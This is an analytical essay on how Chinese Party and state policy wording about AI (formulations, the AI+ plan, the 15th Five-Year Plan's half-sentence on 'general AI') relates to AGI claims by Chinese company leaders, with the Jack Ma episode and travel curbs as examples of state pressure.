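# How Beijing's AI policy language shapes what Chinese company leaders say about AGI

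## Who sets the official language on AI, and which company leaders does it concern?

China's leadership has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in the field by 2030. The Communist Party and the government have since settled on describing AI as a technology that should serve the economy, run on Chinese chips and software, and stay safe and controllable. Chinese companies that build large AI models use much of the same language. Several of these companies' leaders also say they are working towards artificial general intelligence, a goal officials seldom mention in their documents.

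Several agencies write the official language on AI, but the phrases they share come from the Party's top leadership. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history of the policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that the science ministry led until about 2020, when the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, took over. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, gained ground. The paper attributes these shifts to leaders' confidence, because they push for growth when they think China is behind and tighten control when they think it has caught up.

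### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though speakers use the term loosely. In *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper on AI governance, Alibaba and a Tsinghua University institute equated AGI with "strong AI" and treated large language models as the start of a leap towards it.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. People often conflate it with AGI. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. In 2024 he forecast that within twenty years AI would do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, which is more than AGI in the sense used here. Both remarks come from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks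 from AI?*, a newsletter survey of Chinese researchers' views.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI that helps build better AI, which speeds up the next round. Chinese executives have a near equivalent, "self-evolution" (自进化). Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told a forum in Wuzhen in November 2026 that leading model companies around the world already run a loop in which models generate data and train themselves while people only score the results. He credited that loop for new models coming out every month, according to the *Zhejiang Daily* report *AI，让人类更轻松更安全* (2026). The loop he described is narrower than full RSI because people still do the scoring.

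### What an official formulation is

A formulation, *tifa* (提法) in Chinese, is a fixed phrase that the Party approves and then repeats in documents, speeches and the press. Qian Gang, in China Media Project's *Watchwords the life of the party* (2012), called such phrases "political signals or signposts" and stressed that the Party never uses them casually. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research institute RAND, gives four signs of a formulation: officials repeat it word for word, it can be traced to a top leader or institution, it appears in Party documents, and it often joins two competing aims, as "integrated approach to development and security" does.

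Small changes in official wording carry meaning. Until 2013 the Party described the market's role in allocating resources as "fundamental". That year it changed the word to "decisive", and Party outlets explained the difference at length. Leaders argue over such wording in private and publish it once they agree. Lower-ranking officials then repeat it to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai* (表态), or declaring one's position.

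Repeating an official phrase is poor evidence of believing it. Hillman and Ji (2025), in *Language, Discourse, and Hegemony*, argue that compulsory official language in Mao's time silenced dissent even where it changed nobody's mind. Party writers today also complain about outward conformity without belief. Wang cites a senior *People's Daily* editor who urged cadres to oppose "false loyalty". But Wang's evidence concerns Party officials, so it is a weaker inference that founders of private companies repeat official phrases for the same reasons.

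One phrase shows how official AI language passes from Xi Jinping to a state research institute and state media. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, that China's AI should develop in a healthy and orderly way in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction", in the translation from CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Three months later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, repeated the whole phrase with one verb changed in the notice that accompanied a voluntary pledge for AI companies, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts each year with government backing. Two days later the state news agency Xinhua used the phrase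 again in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). The article dropped "China's" and added "always", which turned a domestic instruction into a principle for AI everywhere.

Company leaders follow the official language less closely. Seventeen companies signed an earlier version of the pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). In its preamble, they promise high-level safety in support of "high-quality development", a stock official term. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, so executives put their names to wording from a body close to the state. When they write for themselves, they choose which official phrases to use. Lai Caida, head of the biotechnology company METiS, endorsed the "deep integration" of AI innovation with industrial innovation in his greeting to WAIC 2026, using another phrase from Xi's April 2025 speech.

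Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek, went further with "independent and controllable" (自主可控), Xi's description of the chips and software China needs. In his interview with Li (2026), *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前*, he gave the phrase his own four-part definition, which begins with training models on Chinese chips, not just running them on those chips. It would be risky for an official to redefine one of Xi's phrases so freely.

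### Which texts carry the most weight

Wang's account suggests that Party leaders give the greatest authority, ahead of Xi's speeches, to documents they have approved collectively after long drafting. These are reports to the Party Congress, communiqués of the Central Committee's plenary sessions, and five-year plans. Even the Congress report, which Xi reads out, is formally the work of the outgoing Central Committee, as ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* explains.

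A speech by Xi is the best early sign of where policy is heading, but his colleagues can take years to fully follow it. In 2014 Xi began to argue in speeches that security deserved equal standing with economic development. The Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the five-year plan that followed still put development first. The leadership did not adopt the formulation about integrating the two until 2020. Wang counted 40 references to it in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021.

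AI wording has reached the upper tier of official texts. In July 2024, the Central Committee's plenary session called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes that the session listed this beside cybersecurity and biological security. The table ranks the main kinds of text by how far they can bind the state.

| Kind of text | What it can commit the state to | What it cannot do |
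|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, plenum decisions, five-year plans | Priorities that all ministries and provinces must plan around | Fix details that the drafters left open |
| Xi's speeches, Politburo readouts | A direction that officials are expected to follow and repeat | Prove that the whole leadership has settled the matter |
| State Council opinions | Tasks for ministries and local governments | Impose penalties on a company without a law or regulation behind them |
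| Ministry rules and plans, local plans | Duties, permits and subsidies within one field or place | Bind other ministries or the central leadership |
| *Qiushi* (the Party's theory journal) and *People's Daily* editorials and commentaries | An approved reading of decisions already made | Create policy alone |
| Signed articles by scholars or executives | Nothing | Speak for the Party, even in a Party newspaper |

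Foreign readers quote Politburo readouts more than any other texts on AI. These readouts report study sessions, where an expert lectures the leadership and then Xi speaks. The first session on AI was in October 2018 and the second was in April 2025. At the first, Xi asked for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) puts it, and he repeated the phrase at the second. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safe" and "secure", so English versions differ.

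The State Council uses opinions to direct officials, usually leaving them room to experiment. The AI+ plan of August 2025, on spreading AI through the economy, society and government, takes this form. So does a document on jobs issued on 23 October 2026, in which the State Council's General Office told officials to take care over the scope and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries but did not ban any product. Institutes pick up such texts quickly. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT's January report on AI safety governance, opens with the AI+ plan.

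Technical standards rank below ministry rules, and companies help write them, so at this level some of the people who repeat official language also helped draft it. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) describes standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, as "soft law", meaning they are generally non-binding but useful guidance on what regulators may want. CAICT worked on one of these standards with more than twenty companies. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafters of a guideline on AI applications that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in May 2026.

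Newspapers need the most care because their articles differ in authority. Editorials and articles signed "commentator" in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main paper, have the Central Committee's approval, but other contributions do not have that standing. For example, the paper's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新* (2026) gives company chairman Liu Qingfeng's opinion in approved vocabulary. *Qiushi* also prints speeches by Xi, which keep their original authority. Logogram argues that scholars avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway where the leadership has not yet taken a clear position.

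### The companies and the people who speak for them

According to an official slogan, the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, takes this fairly literally. In this account, central and local governments plan the energy, data centres, chips and training of researchers, and companies compete using these resources.

The largest of these companies were already rich before the current wave of AI. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and its chief executive is Eddie Wu. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, is listed in Hong Kong and still run by its co-founder Pony Ma. ByteDance, which created TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, is privately held. Zhang Yiming founded it, and Liang Rubo is chief executive. In 2021 a state-backed entity took a 1% stake in one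 of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries, along with a board seat. Baidu, the search company led by Robin Li, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Huawei, the telecoms group that makes Ascend AI chips, is owned by its employees.

DeepSeek is the best known abroad of the younger model developers. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, grew out of Tsinghua University, where its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a professor. The company took money from several local-government funds and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, led by its founder, Yan Junjie, listed there the same month. Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was still private at the start of 2026, with Alibaba among its large investors.

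Liu Qingfeng's iFlytek is listed in Shenzhen, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is one of its main shareholders. Liu also submits proposals to the annual session of the national legislature, a political role most of the other founders lack. Wang Xingxing's Unitree makes robots, and he tends to talk about AI that acts in the physical world.

All of these companies except Moonshot and Unitree were among the first to sign the 2024 safety pledge, with ByteDance signing through its cloud business. DeepSeek's signature drew the most attention abroad. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the pledge as converging with what Western developers had promised.

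### The puzzle

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the April 2025 readout did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. In its July 2026 message to WAIC, by contrast, Zhipu wrote that it was running at full speed towards AGI, and in the same sentence offered to contribute a "Chinese solution" to global AI governance, which is standard diplomatic language. *30位企业家致WAIC* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) includes the message among greetings from other executives, many of whom wrote about factories, farms and care for the elderly.

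Observers disagree about what the official silence means. Counting words is a bad guide, as a Party School newspaper warned in 2012 in an article that Wang cites. Two other contributors to the DigiChina forum interpreted the same text differently from each other. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took its emphasis on applications as a sign that China means to compete through adoption instead of racing to AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought that policymakers tacitly support AGI, provided that it proves economically useful and has basic safeguards. If Loke is right, Zhipu is publicly pursuing a goal that its government has chosen not to prioritise, whereas Costigan's view implies that the company and the state may disagree about little more than whether to call the goal AGI.

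## What do Beijing's documents say about AGI and superintelligence?

Chinese officials first put 通用人工智能, a term that can mean AGI, in a national plan in 2017, but they use it rarely. The State Council left it out of the AI+ plan in August 2025, and it took up half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan seven months later. A reader's view of whether Beijing seeks AGI depends on how much weight they give a few short phrases and how they translate them.

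### From a research list to the Politburo

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan uses the term 通用人工智能 (general AI) once. It appears in a box on eight areas of basic theory, where the last research topic listed under "big data intelligence" is data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders the term as "common AI", so searching the English version for AGI will not find it.

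None of the plan's targets depends on general AI. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become a main world centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also expected breakthroughs by 2030 in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence.

The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan calls for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). These systems would keep a person "in the loop" rather than work alone. The plan tells officials to concentrate on risks to jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. Only one line, on international research, comes close to the fear that machines will escape their makers' purposes, and it mentions "robot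 alienation" (机器人异化) without explaining the term.

The term 通用人工智能 (general AI) reached the Politburo in late April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out. In the readout of a quarterly meeting on the economy, the leadership said that China should attach importance to developing general AI (要重视通用人工智能发展), build an environment for innovation, and attach importance to guarding against risks (重视防范风险). In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide noted that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI and interpreted the sentence as a shift in policy. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as "AGI" and led with the leaders' worries about it. The wording allows for both emphases, since the same verb, 重视, applies to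 development and risk. It is a mild verb, used to tell officials to take a subject seriously without assigning them a task.

A few weeks later, Beijing's city government set out the tasks in measures with 通用人工智能 in the title. As Heide describes them, the city would pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, apparently giving priority access to local teams that build large models. Nine founding members of a "data partnership" would supply training data. The city also wanted independent bodies to write tests for models, and researchers to work on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people want.

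The measures include a line about "exploring new paths to AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径), quoted in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 brief from the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank. These paths were brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which acts through a robot or other body. So most of this policy on "general AI" was about supplying large models with chips and data, and the "new paths" were alternatives to those models.

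### What the AI+ plan asks for

The State Council published the AI+ plan, dated 21 August 2025, on 26 August. It addressed the plan to ministries and provincial governments and put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordinating them. The plan calls for "broad and deep integration" of AI with six fields (State Council, 2025, CSET's English version).

| Field | What officials should promote |
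|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science, shared datasets, AI-driven research methods, including in the social sciences |
| Industry | Companies built around AI from the start, AI in factory design and production, farm robots and drones, agents in finance, law and transport |
| Consumption | AI phones, computers, cars and wearables, digital assistants, companion apps |
| People's livelihoods | AI tutors, health assistants, help with elder care, retraining, checks on the risk to jobs |
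| Governance | Online government services, public security, disaster warning, policing of online information, environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

The plan's numerical targets are for adoption, and none of its dates is tied to how capable AI should be. "New generation" smart devices, agents and similar applications should have an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The State Council does not say whether these are percentages of people, households or companies, which makes it easier for local officials to report success. By 2035 China should have fully entered a stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society", in support of the Party's older goal of basically achieving modernisation by then.

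Local governments have tried to beat the national adoption targets. In December 2025 the city of Chongqing issued its own AI+ plan, which brings the 70% target forward to 2026 and sets a target of 80% for 2027. Beijing has set no figure or date for AGI, so local governments have no such target to beat.

The second half of the plan covers what the six fields will need, and it is the part most relevant to companies that train large models. Clause 7 calls for more work on basic theory, new model architectures, and more efficient training and inference (running a finished model). It also backs 多路径技术探索, the exploration of several technical paths, and asks for better tests of what models can do. Clause 9 adds breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. All of this would help a developer aiming at AGI, but it would also help one that only wanted a cheaper customer-service bot, and the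 State Council does not say which it has in mind.

Clause 11 is about open source, the practice of releasing software or models for others to use and adapt. Officials should support communities where developers share models, tools and datasets. Universities may count open-source work towards students' credits and staff achievements. The State Council also wants projects with international influence, so the clause gives companies an official reason to release their models freely, though it does not require them to.

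In clause 12 of the plan, which is about recruiting and keeping skilled staff, the State Council encourages people to explore AI's "uncharted territories" (无人区, literally a zone without people). Readers looking for AGI in the plan will probably notice this phrase, but it supports ambitious research without specifying a goal. It comes straight after a promise to give young researchers more room and just before a sentence about stock options. Xi used the same expression in 2018, when he urged scientists to venture boldly into the uncharted zones of the AI frontier.

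The plan's full Chinese text contains neither 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") nor the Latin letters "AGI", which Chinese executives often use. The safety clause is similarly practical. It names models whose workings nobody can inspect, "hallucinations" (false output that sounds right) and algorithmic discrimination.

### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

General AI reappeared in March 2026, in chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). The chapter encourages innovation in multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text, and in agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. It also includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"). Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, found that this was the plan's closest reference to AGI. She also pointed out that the premier's annual work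 report, released at the same time, does not mention AGI. She concluded that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal, important enough for a five-year plan but not for a one-year plan.

*What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a note from the consultancy Trivium China, called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is correct only if the 2017 research list does not count. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) was more accurate in calling it the first reference since the Politburo's remark in 2023, though it also omitted the 2017 list.

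Both organisations treat "explore" as a hedge, and the rest of the plan supports that reading. Drafters use 探索 ("explore") for things they are willing to try but have not committed to. In chapter 15, for example, officials are to "explore" spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren. The AI chapters use stronger verbs for other goals. Officials should "accelerate" breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, as well as research on efficient training, and "fully implement" AI+. Even for AI-driven scientific research, the wording is "accelerate the exploration of", which is one step stronger than the "explore" used for AGI.

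Trivium went further, suggesting that Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling, or building ever larger models with more data and computing power, is the only route to general AI. The word "paths" is better evidence for this than the verb, which is not enough on its own. The city of Beijing used "paths" in 2023 for alternatives to large models, and the State Council wrote of "several technical paths" in 2025. These phrases suggest that officials want to keep pursuing more than one approach, which is also how Concordia AI reads the plan.

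Another change in wording shows Beijing's priorities more clearly. In 2017 the State Council's goal for 2030 was to occupy 人工智能科技制高点, the commanding heights of AI science and technology. In 2026 the Five-Year Plan called for China to seize 人工智能产业应用制高点, the commanding heights of AI's industrial application. The new phrase soon spread. In August China Electronics News (2026), a trade paper under the industry ministry, repeated it and explained that the core of AI+ is to be guided by applications.

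The plan gives AI far more attention than its predecessor did, so lack of space is a less likely reason for how little it says about AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Concordia AI counted 30 in the new plan. A separate box describes AI+ in the same six fields as in 2025 and doesn't mention general AI.

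### No word for superintelligence

The 2017 plan, the AI+ plan and the Five-Year Plan's three chapters on AI contain no term for superintelligence. A text search for 超级智能, the usual Chinese for superintelligence, finds one match in the 2017 plan. The characters are part of a longer phrase about facilities for large-scale "super intelligent computing", which follows an item on supercomputing centres. A search for 强人工智能, "strong AI", finds matches in all three plans, but each time 强 is the end of a verb meaning "to strengthen" (加强 or 增强), followed by the word for AI.

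All three plans predate Xi's warnings about AI in July 2026, so they cannot show whether the leadership has since adopted a word for superintelligence. Researchers such as Huang Tiejun discuss superintelligence openly, but their articles cannot show this either, because articles signed by individual scholars do not bind the state.

### One Chinese term, two English ones

The term 通用人工智能 can mean "general-purpose AI" as easily as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), because 通用 means "for general use". Its ordinary opposite is 专用, "for a special purpose". In English, "artificial general intelligence" suggests a mind as versatile as a person's, while "general-purpose AI" only means a product with many uses. A third translation, "general artificial intelligence", could mean either. Heide notes that translators choose among the three depending on context.

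State bodies often use 通用人工智能 in the weaker sense. Heide cites the *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, which defined the term in 2023 by universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn, with no comparison to human performance. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024) said that AI had already entered the stage of 通用人工智能, "represented by large models". CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, measured the size of the "general AI industry" in its slides by sales of large language models, so it treated general AI as something companies already sell.

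State-backed scientists can use 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") to mean AI with human-like mental abilities, rather than general-purpose software. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry, works on agents with the core mental abilities of a human. According to the institute's brochure, it set up a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023 that has 通用人工智能 in its name. In 2024 the institute unveiled what it calls the world's first general intelligent agent, a virtual little girl named Tongtong, which the city government included in its annual work report.

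Readers of the Five-Year Plan disagree in the same way. Costigan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions that compare AI to human intelligence. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes it as artificial general intelligence. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report on the draft by the state news agency Xinhua, also uses that term in "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Xinhua's translators do not make policy, but they work for the state and could have chosen the more modest "general-purpose AI".

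The plan's next sentence clarifies 通用人工智能 a little. The drafters want 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) to develop alongside models for particular industries. This shows that they were using 通用 in its everyday sense, as the opposite of "specialised", which supports Costigan. Yet Chinese companies already had dozens of general-purpose large models. If 通用人工智能 meant the same thing, the drafters would be asking researchers to look for a path to something that already existed. The term must refer to AI more general than today's. The drafters don't say how much more general, and they don't mention matching a human being.

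If the term means AGI, the state has endorsed, with little enthusiasm, the goal that Zhipu and DeepSeek proclaim. If it means better general-purpose models, those companies are aiming for much more than the state has asked for. The English word also affects how foreign readers react. One forum post was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, though the plan only says "explore" and the poster complained that it gave AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

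Under Beijing city's measures, a team training a large model could fairly call its work 通用人工智能 and ask for computing power on that basis without believing human-level AI was close, so a founder who uses the Chinese term may just be repeating the name of a support programme. An executive's use of the letters "AGI" is better evidence of ambition, because they come from the American companies that made human-level AI their stated goal.

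### Is AGI central to the strategy?

Jamestown's brief makes the fullest case that AGI is a goal of Beijing's policy. It argues that the Party has aimed for general intelligence since 2017 and has moved it "from implicit objective to explicit policy goal". Local governments tried out the policy first. After the city of Beijing issued its measures, Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions, and Shanghai launched a programme in April 2025 that divided the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The AI+ plan then wrote the goal into national targets. Jamestown does not think Beijing has to choose between AGI and applications. It argues that deployment brings growth and public support, which make it possible to fund frontier research, and that this research keeps China from depending on foreign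 technology.

The argument that the two reinforce each other is plausible, and the plans do call for both, but they offer less support for the claim about AGI. Jamestown says the 2017 plan "defines" new-generation AI to include general AI, but the drafters only put it at the end of a list of research topics. The brief also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means doing well on data that a system did not see in training. Even a spam filter needs to do this, so the phrase need not refer to AGI.

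The brief again treats advanced AI, or AI with many uses, as AGI. It says the AI+ plan sets "AGI-linked targets", but the targets are adoption rates for devices and agents. It says the plan's "AI-native" companies should have "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese text has only 基于人工智能, "based on AI". It also cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting that called for 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, and concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy.

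The Politburo named general AI in 2023, but the State Council dropped the term in the document that Jamestown presents as the high point, so the goal did not become steadily more explicit. Similarly, Jamestown quotes the call to "seize the decisive opportunity" from the readout of Xi's April 2025 session but leaves out 突出应用导向, "highlight application orientation", which is in the readout's headline.

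The local programmes are better evidence, although some of them use the term in its weaker sense. The contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for "innovation applications" of general AI, which could not have meant human-level AI because none existed in 2023. The national key laboratory and the Five-Year Plan's half-sentence are harder to dismiss. The half-sentence appeared five months after Jamestown's brief and showed that someone in the central government still wanted the term in national planning.

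Concordia AI's more cautious reading fits the wording better. It notes that the plan's AI policy largely repeats AI+, in places almost word for word, and judges that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term uses of AI. It also warns that 通用人工智能 may not carry the associations that "AGI" has in English. The plans contain no evidence that Beijing privately gives AGI a high priority, but they cannot rule it out. They show what the leadership wants officials to work on, and the government might have good reasons not to advertise such a priority while the United States is restricting its access to chips.

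Much of the dispute over whether Beijing is seeking AGI is about what counts as seeking it. Under a broad definition, funding chips, basic theory and large models is enough, so Beijing qualifies, along with any other government that funds them. A stricter definition requires a government to name AGI as a goal and direct officials towards it, and Beijing has only gone as far as asking people to explore it. Its published documents support research on general AI but hold officials responsible for AI adoption.

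The Jamestown brief also cites Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who in September 2025 called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The brief takes his statement as a sign that the Party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. No official text goes nearly as far as Wu did. Reading his words as government policy also assumes that executives say what Beijing thinks, which still needs to be shown.

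## How can official wording affect what an executive says?

Official wording can affect what a company leader says in at least four ways. The leader may fear punishment for saying something else, may want money or permission from the state, may be speaking at an event that officials control, or may treat a speech by Xi as a clue to where state support will go next. These influences are hard to prove because none of them requires anyone to give an order. No written instruction from Beijing on how executives should talk about AGI is publicly known. The closest published rules cover chatbots' output and the transfer of technology abroad. Any claim that the state pressures executives over what they say about AGI has to be inferred from how it has treated them over other matters.

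The four channels would leave different traces in what people say, which gives some hope of telling them apart.

| Channel | Steps from official wording to public statement | Speech to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Leaders take a position, someone contradicts it and suffers, and others notice | Few public complaints about policy, whatever the setting |
| Reward | Officials publish priorities, then fund or approve work that fits them, and applicants describe their work to match | Policy terms in applications and at local events, fewer elsewhere |
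| Venue | Officials or state-backed organisers choose the theme and the guests, and speakers adapt | Different language from the same person in different places |
| Guidance | A leader gives a speech, companies work out what the state will support, and they explain their plans in those terms | A similar shift at many companies soon after the speech |

### Fear of punishment

The best-documented case is a speech about finance rather than AI, which Alibaba founder Jack Ma gave on 24 October 2020 at the Bund Summit, a meeting of bankers and regulators in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he also founded, was due to list on the stock market less than two weeks later. The listing was worth about $37 billion and would have been the largest ever. In the full translation by the technology blog Interconnected, Ma called the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital,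 a "seniors club". He said China's problem was the lack of a financial system rather than risk within one, and he accused its banks of thinking like pawnshops. He also said regulators were good at stepping in but poor at watching how a business developed.

Ma quoted Xi twice and gave each phrase his own reading. He used "success does not have to come from me" to argue for accepting the mistakes that come with innovation, and "enhancing governing ability" to argue for regulation that leaves room for growth. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek also redefined one of Xi's phrases, "independent and controllable", but he made it more demanding, in the direction Xi already favoured. Ma used Xi's words against the officials in charge of his own industry, and quoting Xi did not protect him.

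Jack Ma may also have misjudged the occasion. He told the audience that he was basically retired and could speak freely at an unofficial forum. But in a recorded address to the same summit, Wang Qishan, then China's vice-president, had told the financial industry to avoid the "wrong paths" of speculation and focus on preventing risk, according to Elegant and Chandler (2020), in *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*.

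Officials took more than a week to respond to Ma's speech. *China's financial industry, still in adolescence, needs healthy system* (2020), a report in the state-run Global Times, presented the speech as a call for easier access to finance. Mowbray's *Social Media Applauds Jack Ma’s Detailed Critique of China’s Financial Sector* (2020) recorded that a hashtag meaning "Jack Ma dares say it" trended on social media. Then, on 2 November, the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma, Fortune (2020) reported. According to ThePrint, officials told him that Ant's days of relaxed oversight were over but did not discuss the listing. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing and said that Ant might not meet its requirements.

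Accounts differ on how far the speech caused the suspension. According to Al Jazeera's *Chinese President Xi personally halted $37bn Ant IPO* (2020), the Wall Street Journal cited Chinese officials in reporting that Xi personally made the decision. Reuters found that the speech had angered senior regulators and set off new investigations into Ant. But regulators also had a real problem to deal with, because Ant arranged loans and collected fees while banks carried most of the risk. Government rules published on the day of the summons would make Ant fund at least 30% of this consumer lending, when it was funding about 2%. Officials are unlikely to have worked out these rules in the nine days after the speech, so the speech probably explains the timing better than the rules. Other executives may not have cared about the difference, since they had watched a critic lose the world's largest listing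 within a fortnight.

A wider clampdown on technology companies followed, which made them less willing to invest and led to widespread layoffs, according to Business Recorder. Ma became so quiet that Chen (2024) treated his remarks on the promise of AI at Ant's twentieth anniversary as news in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*.

Ma got into trouble for attacking regulators. His ambition doesn't seem to have been the problem, since nobody in authority is known to have objected when he boasted in the same speech about the largest listing in human history. An AI founder who learned from this would stop criticising the Cyberspace Administration but would have little reason to stop predicting AGI. Fear should therefore mainly reduce complaints. Developers do have complaints, but they voice them more quietly. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of first-hand accounts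 for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), describes developers who follow the government's safety rules but regard them as burdensome.

Those rules mostly concern content. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how officials drafted a regulation in 2023 that would have required all training data to reflect "core socialist values". The final version covered only what a model shows to the general public. Companies must also tell the government how their algorithms work, and regulators watch an app more closely if they think it has more influence on public opinion. These rules apply to products, not founders' interviews, but a founder whose chatbot depends on the goodwill of the officials who police online speech has a reason not to annoy them.

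One set of draft rules, from December 2025, goes a little further. It covers AI services with "humanlike" interaction, such as MiniMax's companion app Xingye, and would forbid companies to have "design goals of replacing social interaction". An executive who told investors that an app would replace people's friends could be supplying evidence against the company. The draft gives executives a reason to be careful about how they describe their aims, though for companionship rather than AGI.

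#### Limits on travel

Officials have put more direct pressure on AI leaders over travel. In early 2025 the authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). They also discouraged trips to American allies unless absolutely necessary. Anyone who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on returning, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met.

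The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain them as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request. Their warnings were advice, not a formal ban. GZERO Media (2025) traced them to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

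The advice later became a requirement for some people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By May 2026 they needed approval from government agencies before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September officials extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, which cited a Bloomberg story. Such controls had previously applied mostly to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

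The effect of official wording on executives rests only partly on published law. Border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not people with legitimate reasons to travel. The provision covers technology transfer, so a founder would not break it merely by telling a foreign audience that AGI is near.

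The travel controls probably affect where executives speak more than what they say about AGI. An executive who expects questions from officials after a trip has good reason to be guarded about chips and training methods, but a general statement such as "we are working towards AGI" gives away no secrets. The controls also distort the evidence available to foreigners, because executives make fewer unscripted appearances abroad, so domestic events make up a larger share of the record.

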